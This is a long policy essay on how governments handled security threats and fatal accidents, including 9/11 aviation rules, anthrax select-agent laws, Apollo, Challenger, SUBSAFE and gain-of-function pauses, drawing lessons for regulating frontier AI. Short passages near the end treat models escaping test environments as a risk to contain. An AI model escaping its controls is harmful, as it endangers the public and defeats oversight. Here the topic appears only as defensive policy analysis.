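The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller have long argued that the United States overspends on security against terrorism. According to an abstract of their work quoted in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011), the increase in domestic security spending came to more than $1 trillion over the decade after 9/11. Aviation security accounts for about $10 billion a year.

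In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) estimate the chance that a terrorist group trying to get a bomb onto an airliner would get past each of 18 obstacles. These include police work, checkpoints, other passengers and the possibility that the bomb fails. They multiply the estimates and conclude that the attack would fail about 93 percent of the time.

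Air marshals contribute almost nothing to that figure. In the model, they are on one flight in five and stop a bomber 5 percent of the time when present, so they stop about one in every hundred bombers who get that far. The service cost more than $1 billion in 2016. In other work on hijackings, Stewart and Mueller (2012) report that hardened cockpit doors are worth their cost but air marshals are not. Mueller proposes cutting the marshals' budget by 75 percent, training more armed pilots and adding a second barrier in front of the cockpit.

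One objection is that terrorists adapt. For instance, they might avoid the police and the watch lists by tricking an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb. Stewart and Mueller calculate that this would lower the failure rate from 93 to 89 percent, or to 91 percent after accounting for the timer or pressure trigger the bomb would then need, which is harder to make. Another objection is that the obstacles affect each other, since passengers who expect an air marshal to act may not tackle a bomber themselves. Stewart and Mueller reply that even doubling or halving their estimates makes little difference to the total.

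The model's results depend on judgement, because there is little data on how often each measure works. Without checkpoints, the chance that a bombing fails would fall only from 93.1 to 90.1 percent, but the bomber's chance of success would rise by more than 40 percent, from 6.9 to 9.9 percent. More people might also attempt an attack, which the model leaves out because it assumes the group has already decided to go ahead. The case against air marshals is therefore much stronger than a similar case against checkpoints would be.

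### Why the rules are hard to remove

Stewart and Mueller first published their criticism of air marshals in 2008, and eight years later the service still cost more than $1 billion a year. They say that political pressure, bureaucratic constraints and raw emotion do not excuse such spending. Individual officials' incentives probably matter too. An official who drops a rule shortly before an attack will be blamed, while keeping a useless rule delays each passenger by only a few minutes. Years without an attack don't show whether the rules are needed, because critics can attribute the lack of attacks to a small threat and defenders can attribute it to the rules.

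In 2013 the TSA announced that it would allow small knives on aircraft again. Flight attendants and others objected, and the agency dropped the plan three months later. By then cockpit doors had been much stronger for a decade, so a small knife was far less useful to a hijacker than it had been in 2001.

Security measures can also create groups that defend them, which Patashnik's account of lasting reforms emphasises. In May 2026 the TSA launched Gold+, which would have let private contractors run much more of an airport's security, but it abandoned the programme in August, before any airport had switched. *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'* (Vasile, 2026) reports that the union representing about 47,000 TSA officers had strongly opposed the programme and had sued for records of how the agency developed it. Memories of the attacks help such opponents, as the title *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security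 to a Dangerous Past* (Wimbish, 2026) illustrates. The union has not won completely, because some airports have used private screeners since 2004 and the TSA says it will develop that older scheme.

Officials find it easier to relax a rule when they can say something better has replaced it. When the shoe rule ended, the homeland security secretary credited better screening technology and stricter identity documents, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*. PreCheck members had been keeping their shoes on since 2013, as Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) notes, so the TSA had 12 years of experience with a looser rule. A 2005 law required the stricter documents, but the government did not implement it until May 2025, AARP reports.

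### Tighter control of anthrax research

Before the anthrax letters, American law on dangerous pathogens dealt mainly with their transfer between laboratories. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, a 1996 law required the health department to list "select agents" (microbes and toxins that could threaten public health) and to regulate their transfer.

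After the anthrax letters, Congress also regulated who could possess dangerous pathogens. The USA Patriot Act of October 2001 covered possession of select agents for the first time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biosecurity After 2001*. It barred "restricted persons", including some foreign citizens, from working with them. NIH's *USA Patriot Act* adds that the law made it a crime to hold any biological agent in a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories to register and the government to vet their staff.

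The new rules soon affected ordinary researchers. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a University of Connecticut graduate student who kept some anthrax-infected tissue after a professor asked for a clear-out. Federal prosecutors charged the student with unjustified possession of a select agent. The frozen specimens posed no direct health threat, though someone could have grown anthrax from them.

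The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. An expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had authorised access, so a rule that only kept outsiders away would not have prevented the attack.

### More money for the same research

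While tightening the rules, Congress also paid for far more research on the same pathogens. Biodefence spending by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to well over $1 billion in 2003.

Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) examined the combined effect by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. After 2002, they found more papers, more authors and more organisations working together. But each paper cost about two to five times as much in research funding, and the laws restricted international collaboration, CMU Portugal reports. For anthrax, the average fell from 17 papers per $1 million (about $59,000 each) to three (about $333,000 each), according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

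The new rules may not explain all of that increase. A sudden rise in funding pays for buildings, equipment and new staff long before it produces papers, and the extra projects may be less productive than the first ones. Still, Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* notes that the laws added many procedural steps, which would raise costs at any level of funding.

A tenfold rise in funding would let scientists publish about three-quarters more papers even if papers per dollar fell as far as they did for anthrax. The laws may still have held back useful work. Two scientists cited in *Pathogen Security* warned that the rules could hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

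The government later paused some research that makes viruses more dangerous, but the pause followed laboratory accidents rather than the letters. The select agent rules are still in force, though they have begun to fall behind the technology. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) points out that the rules cover whole genomes but not shorter pieces of dangerous genetic material, which companies can now make to order.

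### What an AI crackdown might look like

Securitization means treating an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. If terrorists used an AI model to plan a deadly attack, a government that responded this way would probably impose controls like those of 2001 and 2002.

| Control after 2001 | Possible AI counterpart | Likely effect on frontier work |
|---|---|---|
| Watch lists and vetting of scientists | Identity checks on users and background checks on AI researchers | Small, unless many researchers fail the checks |
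| Dangerous pathogens only in registered laboratories | The riskiest abilities only for approved customers, such as vaccine researchers | Small, though companies lose some sales |
| Hardened cockpit doors | Stronger protection of model weights against theft | Some extra cost and delay |
| Limits on transferring pathogens | Limits on letting the public download weights | Large for developers who publish their weights or build on published ones |
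| Biodefence grants | Public money for models that detect or prevent attacks | Speeds it up |

Such a crackdown could be strict and last for decades without slowing frontier work much. Security checks that slowed all frontier work by 5 percent for three years would cause the same delay as a full halt of only 1.8 months, and new defence funding might offset that delay. Vetting researchers could do more harm, because frontier laboratories employ many foreign citizens, and a rule like the one on restricted persons might exclude some of their best staff.

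Public money would probably matter less for AI than it did for anthrax research. The government was already a major funder of anthrax research and could multiply the field's size with grants, whereas AI companies raise enormous sums from investors. Defence contracts might have a larger political effect, because a government that relied on a company's models to find the next attackers would be reluctant to stop that company from training better ones.

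These two cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the same Congress responded to both attacks within a few months and the first attack shaped the response to the second. An AI attack that killed a few dozen people in a calmer year might not lead to controls nearly as strict.

### How software differs from aircraft and anthrax

The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that people can copy software. A laboratory can lock up its anthrax and account for each sample, and anyone who wants more must grow it. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner might not notice. Once a company has let the public download a model's weights, checking its customers' identities does not stop an attacker who has a copy.

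Controls would work better on models that companies keep on their own servers. A developer can monitor requests for suspicious patterns and close an account within minutes, whereas Boeing has no say over who boards its aircraft. A government would therefore have a strong reason to push AI companies towards hosting models this way, and to restrict new open releases even though it could not recall old ones.

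AI also differs because each new generation may be more useful to attackers. A new airliner is not much more dangerous in a hijacker's hands than an old one, so after the attacks Congress had little reason to restrict aircraft design. If officials believed that the next AI model could help far more people make a weapon, and that its developer could not keep the weights safe, they would have a reason to stop the training run. Developers could respond by offering better security, as airlines did with stronger doors, but that offer would be much less convincing if the attackers had used stolen weights.

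## Fatal accidents in space, submarine and weapons programs

After the attacks of 2001, the US government mostly restricted other people's flights and laboratories. A government faces a harder choice when its own rocket or submarine kills people, because stopping the programme means giving up something it wants. Deaths have rarely ended programmes that a state regards as vital, but they have sometimes changed how the state pursued its goal, usually when it had another way to reach it.

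### Five programmes that continued

The table covers seven accidents, or runs of accidents, in five well-known programmes.

| Accident | Deaths | Length of halt | Main changes | Did the goal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet R-16 missile, 1960 | About 92 | Just over 3 months | More tests of the control system, safer launch preparations | Yes, in service a year later |
| Submarine USS Thresher, 1963 | 129 | None, but limits on depth | SUBSAFE, a system for certifying submarines | Yes |
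| Apollo 1, 1967 | 3 | About 20 months for crewed flights | New hatch, fewer flammable materials, protected wiring | Yes, moon landing in 1969 |
| Space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | 7 | 32 months | New booster joint | Partly, since the shuttle lost most of its satellite business |
| Space shuttle Columbia, 2003 | 7, plus 2 people searching for debris | About 30 months | Less foam on the fuel tank, inspections in orbit | Space station finished, shuttle retired in 2011 |
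| V-22 Osprey aircraft, 2000 | 23 in two crashes | About 17 months | New hydraulic lines and software | Yes, in service in 2007 |
| V-22 Osprey aircraft, 2022–23 | 20 in four accidents | Over 3 months | Gearbox monitoring, with other repairs due in the 2030s | Yes |

The R-16 was a long-range nuclear missile meant to match the American Atlas. According to Smithsonian Magazine, its first flight was planned for July 1961 until Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, moved the date up to mark the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. A prototype exploded on its launch pad while about 250 people were nearby, and Nedelin was among those killed. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* derives a toll of 92 from official lists, while The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives a range of 60 to 150. The missile first flew in February 1961, still ahead of the original schedule.

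The US military grounded its entire fleet of Ospreys, which take off like helicopters and fly like aeroplanes, after a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that the Osprey's rates of serious accidents in 2023 and 2024 were 36 to 88 percent above their averages for the previous eight years. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that the aircraft's long-run record is near the middle for American military aviation. That is roughly right for the Marine Corps version, which usually ranks among the worst ten of 21 types, but hard to believe of the Air Force version, which had the highest accident rate of 37 types in five of nine years.

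The military kept flying the Osprey with two known mechanical faults that will not be fully dealt with until 2033 and 2034, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. The Marines still received their last new Osprey in July 2026, according to *MV-22 Osprey* (Δημητράτος, 2026). An engine on another Osprey caught fire in Arizona that month, but nobody was hurt.

Most of the work on a programme can continue during a halt. NASA kept launching Apollo hardware without crews, and the Saturn V moon rocket first flew ten months after the fire. NASA's own history, *Chariots for Apollo*, argues that the accident gave the rocket, the lunar lander and the guidance system time to catch up with the rest of the programme. Fireproofing delayed deliveries of the lander, which was already late, by another three or four months. By the earlier formula, the halt probably delayed the moon landing by much less than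 20 months, because it stopped only part of the work and NASA later made up much of the lost time.

### Rivalry with another state

Apollo and the shuttle offer a rough test of whether competition with a foreign rival protects a programme after a fatal accident. At the time of the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, the United States was racing the Soviet Union to the moon, and few politicians proposed giving up. That race was long over when Columbia was lost in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that the end of the Cold War removed the most important political support for human spaceflight. Within a year of the accident, the government had decided to retire the shuttle.

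Apollo and the shuttle differed in more than rivalry. When Columbia was lost, the shuttle had been flying for 22 years and one crew had already died on it, whereas Apollo had not yet carried anyone. Rivalry doesn't reliably shorten a halt, since the halt after Challenger, during the Cold War, lasted a year longer than the one after Apollo 1. The Osprey program also survived even though no other country was racing to build a similar aircraft.

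NASA's halt in crewed flights did it little harm because the Soviet Union soon stopped too. In April 1967 a newspaper report headed *APOLLO DISASTER* warned that the redesign might lose the United States first place. Two weeks later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute on a new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, failed. The Soviet Union did not launch another crew until October 1968, the month NASA also resumed crewed flights. An American pause in AI training would similarly be easier to sustain if Chinese laboratories also paused.

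Competition can also help cause the accident. On the day of the R-16 launch, Nedelin received calls from Moscow, possibly from the Soviet leader, asking when the missile would fly. He then sat within 20 metres of the fuelled rocket while technicians worked on it.

### Other protections for a programme

Spending on a project usually leaves behind factories, trained staff and half-built machines, which make finishing it cheaper than starting another. Those savings are a better reason to continue than the money already spent. The spending also creates jobs that politicians want to protect. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel the Osprey in 1989 because of its cost, before any of the fatal crashes, but Congress kept paying for it. By 2025 the US military had more than 400 Ospreys and would have struggled to replace them quickly.

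Secrecy can prevent a public reaction. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of other victims to tell the same story. The Soviet press did not report the truth until 1989, 13 years after the missile had left service. The US Navy could not hide the loss of a submarine with 129 people aboard, but it kept most of the inquiry's evidence secret. A lawsuit forced it to start releasing those records in 2020, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The reaction can also be limited without secrecy, as it was after the Apollo fire, which reporters covered for weeks and which a Senate committee examined in closed hearings that it later published.

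Most of those killed in these programmes were professionals who knew the work was dangerous. Weeks before the fire that killed him, the astronaut Gus Grissom said, "The conquest of space is worth the risk of life." Another astronaut, Frank Borman, helped investigate the fire and then urged Congress to let Apollo continue. A politician who wanted to cancel Apollo on safety grounds would have had to overrule the people at risk.

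Engineers could also propose fixes. NASA replaced Apollo's slow two-part hatch with one that opened quickly, and redesigned the joint that had leaked hot gas on Challenger. Investigators never found what ignited the Apollo fire, and the Navy is still unsure what sank the Thresher, but it was enough to list the conditions that could have caused each disaster and remove as many as possible.

The political reaction also depends on who investigates. Most members of the Apollo 1 board worked for NASA, and the agency persuaded leading members of Congress to delay full hearings until the board reported. The board's report was still harsh, listing many deficiencies in design and quality control, but the board treated Apollo's purpose as settled and considered only how to make the spacecraft safer. The Soviet commission that investigated the R-16 explosion came from the defence establishment, punished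 nobody and planned to resume tests within weeks.

Most of the original members of the Columbia board came from military and commercial aviation. Early on, some of the board's staff thought the shuttle should never fly again, according to The Space Review's *The decision to retire the Space Shuttle*. The board eventually supported further flights but called for the shuttle to be replaced as soon as possible. Outsiders may therefore be more willing to question a whole programme, although three inquiries are too few to separate the outsiders' influence from that of the surrounding politics.

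### Why submarine safety rules outlasted NASA's

The Navy's reforms after the Thresher have lasted for more than 60 years, while many of NASA's reforms after Challenger faded within 15. The Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE within two months. The system covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine return to the surface. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), inspectors will not certify a submarine without written proof that workers used the right materials and tested them, even if the work is good.

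The United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE. No certified submarine has ever sunk. Comparing the two periods somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the earlier losses came before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were much cruder.

NASA created a safety office after the Challenger accident, but did not give it the direct authority over safety work that the official inquiry had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that pressure to meet schedules and a "silent safety program" had returned by 2003. The shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade.

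To keep the disaster in mind, SUBSAFE staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on a submarine's first trials, so they share the risk if the work is bad. Even so, a review in the mid-1980s found that people had begun to treat SUBSAFE's standards as goals rather than requirements. The Challenger accident gave that review extra force and so helped to restore discipline in SUBSAFE.

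An AI safety agency with a task as narrow as SUBSAFE's, such as checking that a model cannot escape its test environment, might last longer than one responsible for every harm AI can do. It would also interfere less with frontier work. The Navy has still built several new classes of nuclear submarine under SUBSAFE.

### Accidents that changed direction

The Challenger accident ended the plan to launch nearly all American satellites on the shuttle. President Reagan announced in August 1986 that NASA would stop launching private satellites. The Air Force and intelligence agencies went back to uncrewed rockets, which they could do because such rockets already existed. NASA kept the shuttle for missions that needed people.

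The Columbia accident led indirectly to the shuttle's retirement. The board recommended that NASA recertify the shuttle, which meant checking every part, before flying it beyond 2010. The board chose that year because it expected the International Space Station to be complete by then. Some members thought recertification would be so hard that requiring it would amount to retiring the shuttle. In January 2004 President George W. Bush ordered NASA to retire the shuttle once the station was finished, which would free money for a return to the moon.

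How much the accident shortened the shuttle's life depends on which planned retirement date is used. NASA had planned to retire it in 2012, then moved the date to 2020 after cancelling a possible successor in 2001. The last flight was in July 2011, only one year before the original date but nine years before the revised one. NASA kept sending American astronauts to the station by buying seats on Russian spacecraft.

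Two bomber crashes abroad helped to end the US Air Force's practice of keeping bombers with nuclear weapons in the air at all times. The operation, called Chrome Dome, began in 1961 and was meant to prevent a surprise attack from destroying the bombers on the ground. Three of them crashed in the United States between 1961 and 1964, but the flights continued. In January 1966 a bomber collided with a refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, and two of its bombs leaked plutonium. Two years later another crashed near Thule, in Greenland, and contaminated the ice there. The operation ended the next day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011).

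The Thule crash caused a diplomatic crisis. Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose stated policy excluded nuclear weapons, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election (Nukestrat). The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records four months of negotiations that led to a new agreement between the United States and Denmark.

But the Air Force was already cutting back the flights. By 1966 it had reduced them from as many as 12 aircraft at a time to four, because it had more missiles and better warning of an attack. Senior defence officials had been trying to end the programme for several years (Unredacted, 2013). The crashes gave them an opportunity to do so, much as Kingdon's theory would predict, and the United States still kept its bombers armed and ready on the ground.

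Nuclear testing followed a similar course over a longer period. In the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout sickened islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the others followed. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

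Castle Bravo and the fear of nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both helped produce the treaty. It greatly reduced fallout, but more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests in history took place underground, and weapons laboratories kept designing new warheads. A similar rule for AI might require companies to train dangerous models in isolated, guarded facilities. This could make the public much safer from escaped models while barely slowing development.

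The Hindenburg disaster is closer to a case in which deaths ended a technology. The German passenger airship caught fire in New Jersey on May 6, 1937, killing 36 people, and no large airship carried paying passengers across the Atlantic again. Using helium, which does not burn, might have kept the airships flying. But the United States controlled almost all of the supply and, because relations were hostile, refused to sell it to Nazi Germany. Aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships soon anyway, since they had begun carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and started regular Atlantic services in 1939.

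In each of these cases, the government or the customers had another way to achieve much the same goal. This makes it hard to tell how much the deaths influenced the outcome, because an activity with a good substitute may already be close to ending.

### Programmes that did not survive

Famous programmes that survived fatal accidents are easier to list than programmes that governments dropped. Suppose 20 vital programmes had fatal accidents and ten survived. If histories mention nine of the survivors but only three of the others, a reader will count nine survivors out of 12 and put the survival rate at 75 percent instead of 50.

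Exceptions are easy to find when one looks for them. Britain stopped building large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy stopped building rigid airships after it lost the Akron in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the Macon in 1935. The Navy also cancelled Sealab III, an experiment in living on the seabed, after a diver died preparing it in 1969. It kept the underlying technique, and its divers later used it to tap Soviet undersea cables.

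If historians call a programme vital because it survived, the claim that vital programmes survive becomes circular. A fairer test of importance would use evidence from before the accident, such as the programme's share of the budget. Sealab would fail this test, while Apollo would pass easily, since NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending in 1966, mostly for the moon landing. The US Navy's airships are harder to classify, because the Navy had spent heavily on them but many of its officers already doubted their value.

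The claim therefore holds best for a few programmes with very strong political support, and is much weaker as a rule about every technology a government says it needs.

### Whether AI fits the pattern

AI in 2026 has several of the same protections. The United States and China both treat it as a strategic technology, and American senators have cited China when discussing limits on AI. AI companies have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres. They hold most of the evidence about how their models behave, so any investigation would depend heavily on their staff, as the Apollo inquiry depended on NASA's.

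Other protections would be weaker for AI. A grounded shuttle earns nothing, but a data centre that stops training new models can still run existing ones for customers, so a halt would waste less of the investment. Repairs may also be harder to demonstrate. Engineers can show that a new hatch opens, but a company that has retrained a model may struggle to prove that the dangerous behaviour is gone. The Osprey case suggests that a government may accept a promise of later repairs anyway, at least when it badly wants the machine.

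The largest difference between these accidents and an AI disaster is probably who would be harmed. Patients in a hospital that loses power because of an AI system would not have volunteered for the risk, and their families would have no reason to defend the programme. Few of the accidents in the table harmed bystanders. Palomares, Thule and Castle Bravo did contaminate places where outsiders lived or worked, and they led to limits that earlier accidents had not. They are weak evidence that harm to bystanders brings a stronger reaction, because all three also involved radiation, which people especially fear, and angered people in other countries.

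Foreign victims would have less influence over AI than Denmark had over American bombers. The United States needed Danish consent to keep its base at Thule, but an American company does not need Denmark's permission to train a model in Texas. The company would still want to sell the model in Europe, so European governments could demand changes before allowing sales.

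## Accidents that stopped research itself

After most disasters, governments restrict the use of a technology but leave research into it alone. After the Apollo fire, for example, NASA stopped launching crews, but its engineers went on designing spacecraft. The clearest exceptions come from biology. In 1974 biologists gave up some genetic experiments before anything had gone wrong, regulators suspended gene therapy trials after a volunteer died in 1999, and American officials stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 and again in 2025. These are the nearest precedents for a halt to frontier AI work, though most of them stopped less research than they appeared to.

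### Near misses and the 2014 pause

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen to give it new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Virologists hope to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics fear that an altered virus will infect a laboratory worker and start one. The dispute became public when two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

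Three incidents at federal laboratories revived the dispute in the summer of 2014. In June, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. A colleague later noticed bacteria growing on a test plate. The CDC offered antibiotics to 81 staff, although its director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that there was at most a very small chance that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax. Frieden also disclosed that a CDC flu laboratory had accidentally contaminated a harmless sample with H5N1 and shipped it. The receiving laboratory found the mistake in May, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. That month, CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reported that forgotten vials on the NIH campus contained live smallpox virus.

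Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and none of the three incidents involved gain-of-function research. The anthrax team was testing a faster way to detect the bacterium. But the incidents showed that skilled people in respected laboratories make simple mistakes, as the critics had argued. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for curbs on experiments that create potential pandemic viruses, and another group defended the work. On October 17 the White House announced a pause.

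The pause applied to new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Under the published terms (U.S. Government, 2014), an agency head could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. Work under contract had to stop, but officials could only ask scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily, as the U.S. Government explained a month later. Computer modelling could continue. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions.

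The pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months, though officials had planned to finish within a year. It would end only when the government adopted a new policy, so every delay in writing the policy prolonged it. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and made its recommendations in 2016. The health department issued the new rules on December 19, 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day.

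If the 21 projects were equally large and the exemptions took effect at once, this small group lost about 20 months of work to the pause (38 × 11/21). The researchers probably recovered some of that. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his team had been identifying important mutations without live virus and would now propose testing them in real viruses. The pause also affected at least one laboratory abroad. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had to put approved bird flu experiments on hold and hoped to resubmit them.

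### The review system and a second halt

From 2017, a health department panel had to review any project that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it. One criterion was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch pointed out that this was easy to satisfy, because only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. An AI company could similarly argue that training a larger model is the only way to find out what it can do.

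The panel reviewed four projects in about seven years, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a health department page. The government had paused two of them in 2014. Their scientists spent the money on other research in the meantime, and NIH released funds for the original experiments only in 2019, more than a year after the pause officially ended. The panel rejected the riskiest parts of the other two projects. The number of reviews could be low because hardly anyone proposed such experiments, or because NIH seldom referred them.

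The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend such research elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready. NIH extended the cuts to collaborations it did not fund.

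The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026, after 441 days. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Suspensions continue until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up an independent review body. Like the 2014 pause, this one has lasted more than three times as long as officials first planned.

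It has also affected less obviously dangerous work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies interpret it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the bans would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

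The amount of harm does not explain the timing of these halts. In 2014 the government acted within four months of incidents that apparently hurt nobody. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, yet the suspension came more than five years after the pandemic began, once an administration that blamed its predecessor for lax oversight had taken office. Uncertainty about the pandemic's origin probably contributed to the delay, whereas in 2014 nobody doubted where the anthrax samples had come from.

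### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial to find a suitable dose of a gene therapy. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, he did not expect much benefit but wanted to help others. Doctors gave him a modified virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. It set off a severe immune reaction, and he died four days later. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had suffered similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

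The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt any American trial of an unapproved treatment, whoever pays for it. In January 2000 it suspended every gene therapy trial at the university's institute, which soon stopped human trials altogether. Officials also found that researchers running similar trials elsewhere had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems to the National Institutes of Health. One volunteer's death thus led regulators to discover failures across the field and tighten reporting and monitoring everywhere.

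The next halt covered more laboratories but was short. A French trial had successfully treated children born without a working immune system, but two of them developed a disease resembling leukaemia. In January 2003 the FDA stopped all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, as the French trial had. It eased the ban that April after its advisers discussed safeguards for patients with life-threatening diseases, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

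New gene therapy trials dipped for several years after these events but never came close to zero. *Gene therapy* describes a slowdown, which fits that record better than the account in *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, which says development more or less halted until a recent revival. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, 13 years after Gelsinger's death, and regulators have approved many since.

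Stricter rules probably caused only a small part of that delay. Gene therapy had produced few successes in the 1990s, and scientists still had to find safer ways to deliver genes. Investors also lost interest, but biotechnology shares generally began to collapse in March 2000, so the effect of one death is hard to isolate.

Laboratory research continued throughout. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial, could not run human trials for years, but his laboratory kept looking for safer viruses to carry genes. It found the one that delivers Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease that the FDA approved in 2019. A rule that stopped AI companies from testing their strongest models on real networks might likewise slow products for years while researchers kept improving the underlying methods.

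### A halt without a disaster

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria related to those in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

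In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new abilities to make toxins or resist antibiotics, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose method had made such experiments easy, so some of the signers were putting off their own work. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied.

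The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to its risk. NIH turned their recommendations into binding rules for its grant holders in 1976, then loosened the rules repeatedly as the research continued without evident harm.

Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, in April 1976. NIH's rules did not bind companies that took no federal money, and Congress considered bills to cover them but passed none. A seven-month voluntary halt would have been much harder to arrange if investors had already been funding the experiments and expecting products.

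### What made research easy to stop

Four features recur in these cases, although no case clearly has all of them: the accident happened inside a laboratory or trial, one institution had the power to stop the work, few companies depended on the work, and scientists themselves asked for a halt.

| Case | Where the harm or near miss occurred | Who could stop the work | Companies that depended on it | Did scientists ask for a halt? |
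|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No accident, only fear of one | The scientists themselves | Almost none | Yes |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | In federal laboratories, during other work | Federal funders | Almost none | Some did, others objected |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Disputed origin of COVID-19 | Federal funders | Few | Some had wanted stricter rules |
| Gene therapy, 2000 and 2003 | In the trials | The FDA | Some young companies | No, regulators imposed it |
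| Frontier AI in 2026 | Mostly in tests of unreleased or newly released models | No agency with clear legal power over training | All the leading developers | Some have, others object |

These features do not guarantee a halt. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a government laboratory in Beijing, infected nine people and killed one. Officials closed the laboratory, but SARS research continued elsewhere, even though the Chinese state could have ended it and no industry depended on it. The cases in which research stopped also do not prove that any feature is necessary, because they were selected for that outcome.

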